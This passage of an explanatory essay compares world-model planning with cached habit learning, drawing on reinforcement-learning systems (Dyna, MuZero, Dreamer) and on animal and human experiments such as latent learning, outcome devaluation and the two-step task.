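The network might also encode the floor plan but never use it. To show that a model is *causal*, researchers change the encoded state and check whether the output changes to match. For the vacuum, they would edit the activity to encode a position beside the sofa and see whether the robot steers as if the sofa were there. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues did something like this with a network they had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when they held that neuron at one value and negative text when they held it at another.

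These criteria do not measure predictive accuracy. A table that lists every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves with the resulting board would predict boards perfectly, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. They also expect that a model in a general-purpose network will usually be *local*, meaning that it operates on only some inputs. Because real networks satisfy the equations only approximately, a network can meet the criteria even if a model explains only part of what it does.

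The criteria don't cover when a network would form a model. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a learner that always finds the least complex solution. For a single task, computing the answer through the hidden variables is never simpler than computing it directly. With many tasks, the learner can recover the hidden variables once and reuse them. If there are d hidden variables, each a single bit, using them becomes simpler once the total complexity saved across tasks exceeds d². Real networks tend toward simple solutions but don't always find the simplest one, and Zhang and colleagues find that the result is sensitive to architecture. Still, the theorem is a good reason to expect more modeling from systems that do many things than from systems that do one.

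### From a model to a choice

Suppose a rat stands at a junction. Food is three steps away by the left-hand path and six steps away by the right-hand path. Eating is an action of its own and earns a reward of 1. The Bellman equation defines what each place is worth to a rat that always chooses well:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a)[r + γV(s′)]

A place is worth as much as the best action available there. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the place it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes. With γ at 0.9, the place with the food is worth 1, a place one step away is worth 0.9, and a place two steps away is worth 0.81. A planner can find these values without moving, by applying the equation repeatedly to every place in its model until the values stop changing.

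The rat needs to look only one step ahead to choose. Going left leads to a place two steps from the food, which is worth 0.81, so going left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. Going right leads to a place five steps from the food, which is worth 0.59, so going right is worth 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53. The rat goes left because that is worth more.

A rat that learned by Q-learning would also go left, and after enough experience it would have the same two numbers. Q-learning solves the same equation, using one real step at a time instead of the sum over p.

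Now a door closes across the left-hand path while both rats watch. The planner edits one transition, so that going left from the junction leads back to the junction. When it recomputes, left is worth 0.48, since the rat would waste a step and then have to go right. Right is still worth 0.53, so the planner goes right without touching the door.

The cached learner still has a value of 0.73 for left, so it walks into the door, gets no food and returns to the junction. The update compares the old value for left with 0.9 times the best value at the junction, which is still the value for left. With a learning rate of 0.2, each failure lowers the value by only 2%, so it takes 16 failures before right looks better. Most of that delay comes from comparing the outdated value with itself. If the experimenter ended the run after each failure, two failures would be enough.

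If the door reopened, the cached learner would again be slow to adjust. It would keep going right, because that still works, unless it happened to try left. The planner would only have to change the transition back. It can also adapt easily to a new goal. If the rat is thirsty and there is water somewhere in the maze, the planner can keep its map and change only the rewards.

### Keeping the model up to date

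The planner had an easy time because it saw the door close. If it had to find out by bumping into it, it would have to learn from a prediction error, which here means the difference between where it expected to end up and where it did. In a simple table of probabilities, the estimate for the state that actually followed changes by

p̂ ← p̂ + α(1 − p̂)

and the estimates for all the other states shrink by the fraction α. The arithmetic is the same as in the habit rule of Miller and colleagues, but here the number is the probability of an *outcome*.

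With a learning rate of 0.2, one bump leaves the rat thinking that the door will let it through 80% of the time. It would take seven bumps before it gave up and went right, which is fewer than 16 but still slow. A rat that assumed doors are either open or shut would need only one. So how fast a planner adapts depends both on having a model and on what it assumes about how the world can change. If the model's state already includes whether the door is open, the rat only needs to change its belief about the current state, not its transition rules.

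This update doesn't involve reward, so the rat could learn the layout of a maze with no food in it. It needs reward, or some other goal, only to decide how to use what it has learned.

Keller and colleagues tested whether agents could learn a useful model without task rewards. Their agents explored by following internal signals such as curiosity, which favors experiences that the agent's model predicts badly. Task rewards trained only separate components that used the model and could not alter it. In simulated body-control tasks, many of the exploration methods did as well as agents trained on the tasks' rewards. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best method reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the game's rewards. So task rewards aren't necessary for learning a useful model, but they may help by directing the agent toward the parts of the world that matter for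 the task.

### Dyna and MuZero

An agent can use a transition model in two main ways. It can look ahead when it has to choose, as the planner in the maze did, or it can generate practice beforehand for a model-free learner.

Sutton's Dyna, dated to 1991 in *What Are World Models?* (Essentials of EAI Research), takes the second approach. After each real step, the agent updates its cached values as usual and records what happened in its model. It then picks situations it has been in before, uses the model to predict what would follow, and updates its values from the predictions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that Dyna treats these imagined experiences as if they were real. At the closed door, a Dyna rat with our cached learner's values would still need 16 failures, but it could simulate 15 of them with its model.

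MuZero, from DeepMind, looks ahead at the time of choice. AlphaZero searched using a game's actual rules, but MuZero has to learn something that can stand in for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three connected networks:

- h turns past observations into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and gives a reward and the next hidden state, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
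- f gives a policy and a value for any hidden state, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

For each move in a board game, MuZero runs 800 simulations through these networks and picks an action based on how often the search tried each one. In training, it takes a stretch of real play and runs g forward five steps using the actions taken. It then compares its predictions with what happened, but only for the reward, the value and the policy that the search recommended, so it never has to predict the next board or screen.

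MuZero is a hard case because it has the form of a transition model, taking a state and an action and producing a next state, but its hidden state has, as Schrittwieser and colleagues put it, "no semantics of environment state attached to it". They want the model to be *value equivalent*, meaning that a sequence of actions earns the same total reward in the model as in the real world. Suppose a maze has two arms of the same length, one red and one blue, with equal food at each end. Once the rat is inside either arm, the best action and its value are the same, so MuZero could represent both arms with a single hidden state. This works until someone moves all the food to the red arm. A model that had merged the arms couldn't represent that change. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which builds on MuZero, describes MuZero as not explicitly learning the environment model.

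Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined how much of the world MuZero captures by training versions of it with an extra network that turned hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were good for a few imagined steps and blurry after 20. The decoded pictures were worse in three Atari games, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong. The training also pushed the hidden states to be easy to decode, so ordinary MuZero, which is trained without that pressure, might capture less.

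Jinke He and colleagues kept MuZero's training objective unchanged and tested whether its model predicted rewards correctly. The more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data, the less accurate the model's predictions were for it. This matters because planning is meant to find a better policy than the current one. MuZero partly reduces this problem because its policy network steers the search toward familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. They speculate that the model's main function may be to give the policy and value networks richer representations.

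The original results in Go don't fit that suggestion very well. MuZero played Go about as well as a search that used the real rules, even with about 100 times as much search time per move as in training. But in Atari, more search helped only slightly, and a version that used the policy network alone also played well. I am inclined to judge the model separately in each domain, and to call it a real transition model for Go and a much more limited one for Atari.

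### Dreamer

The Dreamer line of agents is closer to the ordinary idea of a world model. Its main forerunner is a 2018 system by David Ha and Schmidhuber. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, one network compressed images, a second predicted future compressed images, and a controller trained on those predictions instead of the real environment.

Dreamer trains the compression and the forecasting together. At each step it combines a memory of the past with an estimate of what is uncertain, and uses both to predict the reward and reconstruct the current image. An actor-critic then trains on sequences the model generates. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper on the third version, tested which training signals mattered by stopping either the reward and value signals or the image signal from shaping the model's representations.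 Performance depended mostly on the image signal. The third version was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a specially designed sequence of lessons.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) went further in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play and never played the game during training. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, with the world model frozen, its policy improved by reinforcement learning on sequences that the model generated.

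An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond in Minecraft. Dreamer 4 got one in 0.7% of hour-long episodes, and no earlier agent had done so from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a large vision-language model trained to imitate the same players.

The model learned most of what it knew from video with no record of the players' actions. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video had action labels, the model still got 85% or 100% of the benefit of having them all, depending on how Hafner and colleagues measured its predictions. What it learned from labels in Minecraft's ordinary world also carried over well to two other regions of the game, one full of lava and the other of black towers, which it had seen only in unlabeled video.

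Human players could also play inside the model, where they completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model that Hafner and colleagues tested. However, Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed over time. It is an excellent transition model but would do badly on Marcus's requirement of persistence.

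In 2026, much of the work on Dreamer has been about whether the model needs to reconstruct images. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces Dreamer-CDP, which doesn't, and argues that reconstruction can make the agent focus on visually rich details that are irrelevant to the task. Keller and colleagues compared the third version of Dreamer, which uses reconstruction, with two variants that predict or match internal representations. Reconstruction was generally better, though one of the variants transferred well to new tasks when the agent sensed its joints directly. In July a small team released OpenDreamer, an open reproduction of Dreamer 4 described in Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026).

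Older versions are still in use. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026), from November, adapts the third version to problems where an agent must choose both a type of action and its exact settings. According to its overview, trained agents in this line act by running their encoder, memory and policy once. They use the model to keep track of the current state, but they imagine the results of actions only during training, not before each choice. If a door closed after training, such an agent might adapt because its policy had learned to respond to closed doors, but it wouldn't recompute its route as the planner in the maze did.

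### What can go wrong

A learned model is usually wrong somewhere, and planning tends to favor routes whose value the model overestimates. Suppose the rat's model includes a nonexistent gap in a wall that would put the food two steps away. The imaginary route is worth 0.81, more than the real one at 0.73, so the rat heads for the wall. Researchers call this systematic error *model bias*. A rat that keeps learning will discover its mistake, but an agent that trains only on recordings won't. To guard against this, Hafner and colleagues penalized Dreamer 4's policy for straying too far from what the human players did. They also avoided training the world model on a disproportionate amount of successful play, which would have made its predictions too optimistic.

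Small errors also compound, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it has a 37% chance of still being right after 100 steps. Compounding is presumably part of why MuZero's imagined Atari screens got much worse beyond five steps, the length it had trained on. Dreamer 4 is less sensitive to small flaws in its past predictions because it adds a little noise to them when it generates new ones.

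The usual remedy is to predict a short way ahead and use a learned value for everything after that, as MuZero and Dreamer do. But the learned value is cached, so if the closed door is beyond the point where the prediction stops, the agent has the same problem as the cached learner.

Using a world model to choose actions also takes computing time. With four possible actions per step, there are over a million possible sequences of ten actions. MuZero manages with hundreds of simulations because it uses its networks to choose which ones to run. In Atari, the benefit of more simulations leveled off at around 100, and Guei and colleagues found that very large searches could make MuZero play worse. Dreamer shifts the computation to training, which for Dreamer 4 took 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialized AI chips.

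In Craftax, Keller and colleagues found that extra imagined practice inside a fixed world model could improve an agent's initial performance on a new task but make it worse at adapting once it began gaining real experience.

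## Behavioural tests that tell habit from planning

The two rats' choices in the maze did not show which one was the planner until the door closed. Success alone cannot show whether a learner is planning or acting from habit, because both accounts are meant to explain how animals come to do well. In a useful test, the experimenter changes something after learning, lets the learner find out about the change without practising the response, and then observes what it does first.

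In the 1940s, Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and a colleague ran such a test in the plus maze. As Goodman describes it, the rats always started from the same arm and found food in the same arm. The only landmark was a ten-inch reflective disc, which Blodgett then moved to the opposite side of the room. Rats that had been steering by the disc turned the other way, while rats that had learned to turn a particular way turned the same way as before.

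A test like this can distinguish only between explanations the experimenter has thought of. Tolman's group had also considered whether rats follow marks on the path itself, such as a pattern of knotholes, but dismissed this explanation because of earlier experiments. Psychologists eventually found that rats could rely mainly on either places or turns, depending on conditions such as the amount of training and what the rats could see.

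### Latent learning

If animals learn only through reward, an animal that gets no reward should learn nothing. *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) describes a 1930 experiment in which Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this prediction with three groups of rats in a difficult maze. One group found food at the end every time, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11 on.

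The third group's errors dropped abruptly once there was food on day 11, and it then made fewer errors than the rats that had been eating there all along. On a strict reading of the law of effect, it should have started learning only that day and improved as slowly as the first group had in its early days. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the maze without showing it, which psychologists call *latent learning*, and that reward affects whether an animal uses what it knows.

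The speed of the change is also hard to explain with cached values. If value spread back one step per run, it would take about a dozen runs to reach the entrance of a maze with a dozen junctions.

But the unfed rats also made somewhat fewer errors over time, which gave Tolman's opponents a counterargument. In his doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Philip Jensen (1957) notes that rats can learn to avoid dead ends in as little as 15 minutes of exploring, with no food present. So by day 11 the rats already had some preference for the correct path, and a theory without maps only has to explain why food made that preference stronger.

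Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale offered an explanation of this kind. In Hull's theory, an animal's tendency to respond is its habit strength multiplied by its drive. Suppose that after ten days the habit of taking the correct turn at a junction has a strength of 0.5 and the habit of entering the dead end has a strength of 0.4. With a drive of 1, the two tendencies differ by only 0.1. Once the rat has found food, the sight of the maze arouses a drive for food. If this raises total drive to 3, the difference grows to 0.3 and errors fall suddenly, although neither habit has changed and the rat has no map.

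Jensen's thesis tested a different explanation, in which rats come to avoid dead ends because they tire of the cues there while confined. His experimental rats explored a large maze for six hours over two days, while others spent the time in a small one. When he then put food in the large maze, the explorers did better, as expected. They had no such advantage if he had blocked off the dead ends during exploration, or if he used an open maze without dead ends. Jensen thought the open-maze result counted against Tolman, because exploring should have given the rats a map. That conclusion seems too strong, because many routes in the open maze led to the food, so a map may not have helped much, and failing to find a difference between small groups of rats is weak evidence that there is none.

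The details of the exploration also matter in other experiments. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* cites an older study in which the way rats first experienced a maze significantly affected how well they later learned to find reward in it.

*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found persistent errors, including the claims that latent learning proves reinforcement unnecessary and that behavioral theories couldn't explain it. Even Tolman's critics granted that his experiments were hard for stimulus-response theory to explain. But MacCorquodale and Meehl complained that he had no clear theory to replace it and that his "maps" were metaphors, as *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) recounts. Delmore agrees that the maps were metaphors,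 and argues that Tolman never meant them as representations in the rat's head.

A shortcut would be better evidence of a map, since a rat can't have a habit of taking a path it has never taken. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats on a winding route to food, then blocked the route and opened 18 new alleys. Few rats chose the alleys next to the old one, and by far the most popular alley led toward the food. But the only light in the room during training was a lamp behind the food, so the rats may have learned only to head for the light. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of attempts to repeat the experiment, found poor replicability and little evidence of shortcuts.

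An experiment with salt avoids most of these problems. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that pressed a lever, some for water and some for a salt solution. The rats weren't short of salt, so the saltiness was irrelevant to them then. Later the experimenters deprived both groups of salt and let them press the lever without giving them any liquid. The rats that had earned the salt solution pressed more. A drive that strengthened every habit equally wouldn't produce this difference, because both groups had learned the same response to quench the same thirst. The rats must have learned something about what the lever delivered.

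### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation turns that idea into a general test. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and got another kind for free. The experimenters then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, so that it stopped wanting that kind, and later put it back with the lever. Rats that no longer wanted the pellets they had earned pressed less than rats that no longer wanted the free ones.

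The lever delivered nothing during this last stage, which psychologists call testing in *extinction*. If it had still delivered pellets, a rat could have learned that pressing now had a bad result by pressing and tasting them, and a cached value would have fallen too. Without pellets, a rat can connect the illness with the lever only if it knows that the lever produces those pellets.

Adams reported in 1982 that this sensitivity disappears with practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back after the devaluation, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

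The well-trained rats may still have known what the lever was for. Dolan and Dayan review experiments in which damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, left rats sensitive to the outcome even after long training. Damage to the inner part made them insensitive to it early in training. So practice seems to build a habit that overrides knowledge of the outcome, and that knowledge can guide behaviour again if the habit is gone.

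*Contingency degradation* leaves the reward as attractive as ever and removes the reason to work for it. Psychologists often measure the contingency as

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a press brings a pellet 10% of the time and not pressing brings nothing, so ΔP is 0.1. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that any moment without a press also has a 10% chance of bringing one. A press still brings a pellet 10% of the time, but ΔP is now zero, so pressing no longer improves the animal's chance of getting one. A goal-directed animal presses less. A pure Thorndike connection shouldn't weaken, because satisfaction follows the response as often as before.

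Contingency degradation separates habit from planning less clearly than devaluation does, because the animal experiences the new arrangement while it is responding. If a Q-learner also stores a value for waiting, each free pellet would raise that value, and the learner would eventually stop pressing, as a planner would. The test therefore rules out only a learner that does nothing but strengthen rewarded responses.

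### Do people form habits this way?

Adams's result has been hard to repeat in people. Dolan and Dayan report an early success by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, who gave one group a little training and another a lot, then had participants eat one of the food rewards until they were tired of it. Afterwards, only the group with little training responded less for that food. However, *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, cites later studies in which extended training did not produce habits (de Wit et al., 2018; Pool et al., 2021).

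In Pool's study, about two thirds of the participants responded roughly equally for the food they still wanted and the food they didn't, as expected of a habit. The other third responded much more for the food they wanted, enough to make the group as a whole look goal-directed. This suggests that habits are more common than group averages imply, though it doesn't show that practice caused them.

Even in rats, the effect appears only under particular conditions. It develops faster when the first lever press after a period of time is rewarded than when a certain number of presses is required. It does not appear in rats that learn two actions with two different outcomes, which is odd, since people have many choices and still form many habits. Watson and colleagues also describe mice that learned to press the same lever for the same food under both schedules, each in a different setting, and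 were goal-directed in one setting and habitual in the other.

The devaluation test identifies a habit when an animal responds as much for an unwanted outcome as for a wanted one. A confused animal would do the same, and so would one that hadn't learned which lever did what. A study with few animals can also miss a real difference. So although sensitivity to devaluation is good evidence that an animal knows what its action produces, insensitivity is much weaker evidence of a habit.

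### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment tests each animal once, at the end. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task for people that includes a small test after every choice.

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) used a simplified version of the two-step task in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. A participant chooses between two abstract pictures, A and B. Picture A leads to one box 70% of the time and to a second box the other 30%, and B does the reverse. The box then pays a coin or nothing. Each box has its own chance of paying, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant has to keep learning.

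The informative trials are those where a choice leads to its less likely result. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands on pink, which is unlikely after A, and gets a coin. Should they choose A again?

A simple model-free learner credits the coin to the choice that came before it. If A and B both had a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, A rises to 0.6 and the learner repeats it. A model-based learner credits the coin to the pink box, whose estimated chance of paying rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while blue stays at 0.5. It then works out what each picture is worth:

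A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The model-based learner therefore switches to B, even though it was just rewarded after choosing A, because B is more likely to lead to the pink box. If there had been no reward in the pink box, the same calculation would give 0.47 for A and 0.43 for B, so the model-based learner would stay with A while the model-free learner would switch to B.

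After a common transition the two learners agree, so only the rare ones tell them apart. Gillan and colleagues measured this with a regression on whether people repeated their last choice. In their second experiment, with 95 participants, the result for someone of average sensitivity to devaluation was

log-odds of repeating = 1.62 + 1.06R + 0.05T + 0.24RT

where R is 1 after a coin and −1 after no coin, and T is 1 after a common transition and −1 after a rare one. A purely model-free learner would have only the R term, apart from the constant, and a purely model-based one would have only the RT term. Turning the log-odds back into percentages gives the last column here:

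| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner | How often people repeated (Gillan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | Repeats | Repeats | 95% |
| Rare transition, coin | Repeats | Switches | 92% |
| Common transition, no coin | Switches | Switches | 59% |
| Rare transition, no coin | Switches | Repeats | 68% |

People's choices mixed the patterns in the two columns. They tended to repeat their last choice, and were much more likely to do so after a coin, even when the coin followed a rare transition. But the kind of transition also affected their choices, in the direction expected if they were using a world model. Daw and colleagues had found a similar mixture.

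### From the two-step task to devaluation

On the usual theory, people are sensitive to devaluation because of the model-based part of this mixture. Gillan and colleagues checked this by giving the same people both tests.

In the first experiment, 90 people played two of these games, one for gold coins and one for silver, and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials they learned that the container for one color was full, so further coins of that color were worthless. It now made sense to stop playing that game and save the cent. Participants could no longer see what their choices led to, for the same reason that rats do this test without pellets.

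On a scale where 10 means playing only the game that still paid and 0 means playing both equally, people's scores clustered at the two ends. Those who had shown more model-based learning earlier were more likely to stop playing the worthless game. For someone one standard deviation above the average in sensitivity to devaluation, the model-based effect was about double the average, and for someone one standard deviation below, there was no such effect.

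When Gillan and colleagues let participants take coins freely from a display, participants took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. This preference did not predict who kept paying to play, so those people had not simply missed the announcement.

In the first experiment, the color of the screen's border showed which coin was at stake, so a participant could have reasoned "silver is worthless" without using anything learned in the game. The link to model-based learning remained when a second experiment ruled this out. It used a single game in which one box paid gold and the other silver, so participants had to know which picture usually led to which box to avoid the worthless coin.

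The strength of *model-free* learning, however, did not predict habits in either experiment. If habits were cached values, one might expect the people who relied most on past reward to keep responding after devaluation. Gillan's habitual participants differed from the others only in how little they planned. This fits the complaint that devaluation tests detect a lack of planning more than they detect habits, and also Miller and colleagues' view that habits aren't made of values. The result is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching someone to plan would protect them from habits, although the paper's title suggests it would.

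### Imitation planners and mistaken ones

The two-step task assumes that a model-free learner uses only the choice it made and whether it got a coin. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that a more sophisticated model-free learner could imitate planning by treating the result of the last trial as part of its current situation. It would then have four situations, such as "pink paid" and "blue didn't pay", with two choices in each, so it would store eight cached values. Because boxes that have just paid are somewhat more likely to pay again, it would learn over many trials that B is the better choice after "pink paid". It would then switch to B after a rare rewarded transition, as a planner would, even though it stores nothing about where B leads.

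This is unlikely to explain Gillan's results. If a box's chance of paying is equally likely to be anywhere from 25% to 75%, a single coin raises the best estimate from 50% to only about 54%, which makes B better than A by less than two percentage points. Nobody could learn a difference that small by trial and error in 200 trials. The explanation is more plausible for animals, which may do the task for thousands of trials, often in versions where one box pays far more than the other.

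The opposite mistake is also possible, because a planner with the wrong model can look model-free. Someone who thinks that the picture itself affects the chance of a coin will choose A again after a rare rewarded transition, which is good planning given that belief. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that much apparently model-free behavior comes from planning with a wrong model, after finding that people given clearer instructions behaved almost entirely like model-based learners.

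Instructions make a large difference. Gillan's participants watched 20 demonstrations, practiced for 20 trials, and had to answer seven questions about the game without an error before they could start. When people get no explanation and have to work out the structure themselves, most look model-free at first, and only a minority come to look model-based through experience. Many more do once someone tells them how the task works. The mixture of model-free and model-based behaviour that the task measures therefore depends partly on what people were told, and reading it as a fixed trait would be a mistake.

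Language models' behaviour on these tests is even harder to interpret. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave the two-step task to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a written story about traveling to planets in search of treasure, and its choices showed signs of model-based learning. In 2025 Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, an existing language model that they had trained further to predict more than ten million choices people had made in psychology experiments. When Centaur made its own choices in the two-step task, some runs looked model-free, some looked model-based and some were mixtures, much like a human population. Because Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, a run that looks model-based could come from planning or from a good prediction of what a planning person would choose next.

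### Planning from model-free training

GPT-3's parameters didn't change while it was playing, so anything it learned about the planets was in its internal activity as the text of the game grew longer. Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind had shown in 2018, in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, that reward training alone can produce this kind of learning.

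A recurrent network, which carries some activity from one step to the next, received its own last action and reward as inputs. An actor-critic method, which is model-free, trained it on many separate rounds of a two-step task. The network's parameters were then frozen, so the training algorithm could no longer change it. In new rounds the network still adapted to whichever box was giving rewards, and it showed the model-based pattern, switching after a rare transition that ended in reward and staying after a rare one that didn't.

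The actor-critic slowly adjusted the network's parameters over many rounds, until the network could learn quickly within a single round by changing its activity. A psychologist who saw only the network's choices would call it a planner, even though its training was model-free.

It is harder to tell whether the network plans, because two strategies would produce the same pattern of repeated choices. The network might predict where each picture leads and compare the results. Or it might only track which box is giving rewards and use a rule in its parameters to choose picture B when it's the pink box, which is close to the strategy that Akam and colleagues described.

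Swapping the transitions, so that A usually leads to pink, would help to distinguish a fixed rule from a transition model. A network with the fixed rule would keep choosing the wrong picture, while one that kept its transition model up to date would recover after seeing where its choices now led. Which one a network learns may depend on whether the transitions varied during training. If the transitions are always the same, a fixed rule gets as much reward as a model does. If they change from round to round, the rule fails about as often as it works, and the same actor-critic method will favor parameters that let the network work out the transitions as it goes.

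## Several models and controllers combined in one decision

People's choices in the two-step task looked partly like planning and partly like repeating whatever had just been rewarded, so a single decision may draw on more than one system. Some researchers claim more broadly that competent behavior comes from many partial models that are updated separately and combined when a decision is needed.

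The claim that several models and controllers are combined in one decision covers three ideas, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others. A brain or a machine might have several *controllers*, procedures for choosing actions, such as a planner and a store of habits. It might have several models of the same thing, such as one for lifting a full milk carton and another for lifting an empty one, and have to work out which fits. Or it might have models of different parts of the world, such as the streets of a city and the opening hours of its shops. These last models aren't alternatives, because someone who wants to buy milk late on a Sunday needs both.

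### Which controller decides?

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that when a rat's planner and its cached values give different estimates of what pressing a lever is worth, the brain uses the less uncertain estimate. In their model, each controller has a probability distribution over how likely an action is to lead to reward eventually. If the planner's distribution has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.02, and the cache's has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01, the rat acts on the cache's estimate because its variance is lower. Uncertainty here means not knowing the probability of reward, so if the rat knows that a lever produces reward exactly half the time, the lever's value is not uncertain.

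The two controllers' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. Cached values spread backward from the reward one step at a time, so early in training the planner uses the same experience more efficiently. But planning takes computation, and Daw and colleagues assume each step of search adds some noise. After enough practice, the cached values become more certain than the planner's estimates for actions several steps from the reward.

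The model would explain why heavily trained rats stay goal-directed if they have learned two actions with two different outcomes, because their experience is spread over more actions, which leaves less data about each. The model also assumes that the world may change, so old data gradually stop counting and the cache never becomes as reliable as planning. The simulations also reproduced the finding that heavily trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want but go less often to the tray where it arrives. Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so planning it adds little noise. The evidence from real rats is weaker here, since the difference was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups.

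Without the assumed noise, the planner's estimates would stay less uncertain than the cached values throughout. An estimate can also have low uncertainty and still be wrong. When pellets have made a rat ill, the cached value of the lever is wrong, but its variance is as low as before because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. So this kind of arbitration works well only if each controller estimates its own accuracy well.

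### The cost of thinking

Planning also takes time and attention. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, by O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, points out that planning could help a predator stalking its prey but be ruinous for prey that has to run. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, describes an experiment in which people who had to keep numbers in mind during the two-step task showed almost no sign of planning. It proposes that the brain compares how much reward each controller earns in the task at hand, and subtracts an amount for the effort of planning.

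The standard two-step task turned out to be a poor test of this. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) showed that planning brings no more reward in that task than simpler learning does. Among 197 people, those who planned more did not earn significantly more. The paper therefore introduced a new version with two starting screens, each offering a choice between the same two places. A planner that learns from one screen that a place gives high reward can use that knowledge on the other, while a model-free learner has to learn about each screen separately. In this version, people who planned more did earn more, with a correlation of 0.55.

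In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), the same three researchers told participants at the start of each trial whether its rewards would be five times as large as usual. Participants planned more on high-stakes trials in the new task, but not in the original one, where planning doesn't increase rewards. So the chance to win more money wasn't enough by itself to make them plan more. Uncertainty alone can't explain the result either, because raising the stakes makes neither controller more accurate.

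Working out whether thinking is worthwhile is itself thinking, so there is a risk of infinite regress. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain avoids this by learning from experience how much reward each controller brings in a given kind of task. In effect, a cached value would decide when to plan. This takes little computation, but presumably makes people slow to notice when planning becomes worthwhile in a familiar task.

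The two proposals are compatible if the comparison of costs and benefits includes uncertainty, as it does in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026). It is less clear whether the brain has an arbitrator at all. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (2019) found that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of whichever controller was more reliable at the time. But this is a correlation, and *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) argues that nobody knows whether an arbitrator regulates the two systems.

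It isn't settled what the controllers are. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalyzed data from 594 people, most of whom had to learn which of three responses went with each picture. With only two or three pictures to learn, people avoided repeating their mistakes, but with six they mostly did not. The best explanation combined a short-lived working memory with a habit process that ignored reward, like the one Miller and colleagues proposed. The habit process would perform at chance on its own, but when working memory guides it toward good responses, the combination looks much like standard reinforcement learning. So a combination can be competent at something that one of its parts cannot do at all, and neither part here is a model of how the world changes.

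### Planning that trains habits

Controllers can also cooperate. Dolan and Dayan point out that if the planner mostly trains cached values, those values could control behavior without the planner ever taking over. Sutton's Dyna program works this way, using a model to generate practice for a model-free learner.

Kool and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto looked for something similar in people. Participants first learned that choice A was better than choice B on an opening screen. They then practiced only on the later screens and found that the screen B led to paid more. Finally, they returned to the opening screen, where the experimenters told them that only the choice made there would count. A planner who believed this should have stuck with A. So should a learner with ordinary cached values, because those values had had no chance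 to change. But people shifted toward B, as they would if they had been mentally replaying the opening choice and updating its cached value.

Other results fit this explanation. A distracting task during practice on the later screens reduced the shift, and a short rest before the final choices restored much of it. Distraction during the final choices had no effect, which suggests that people weren't planning at that point.

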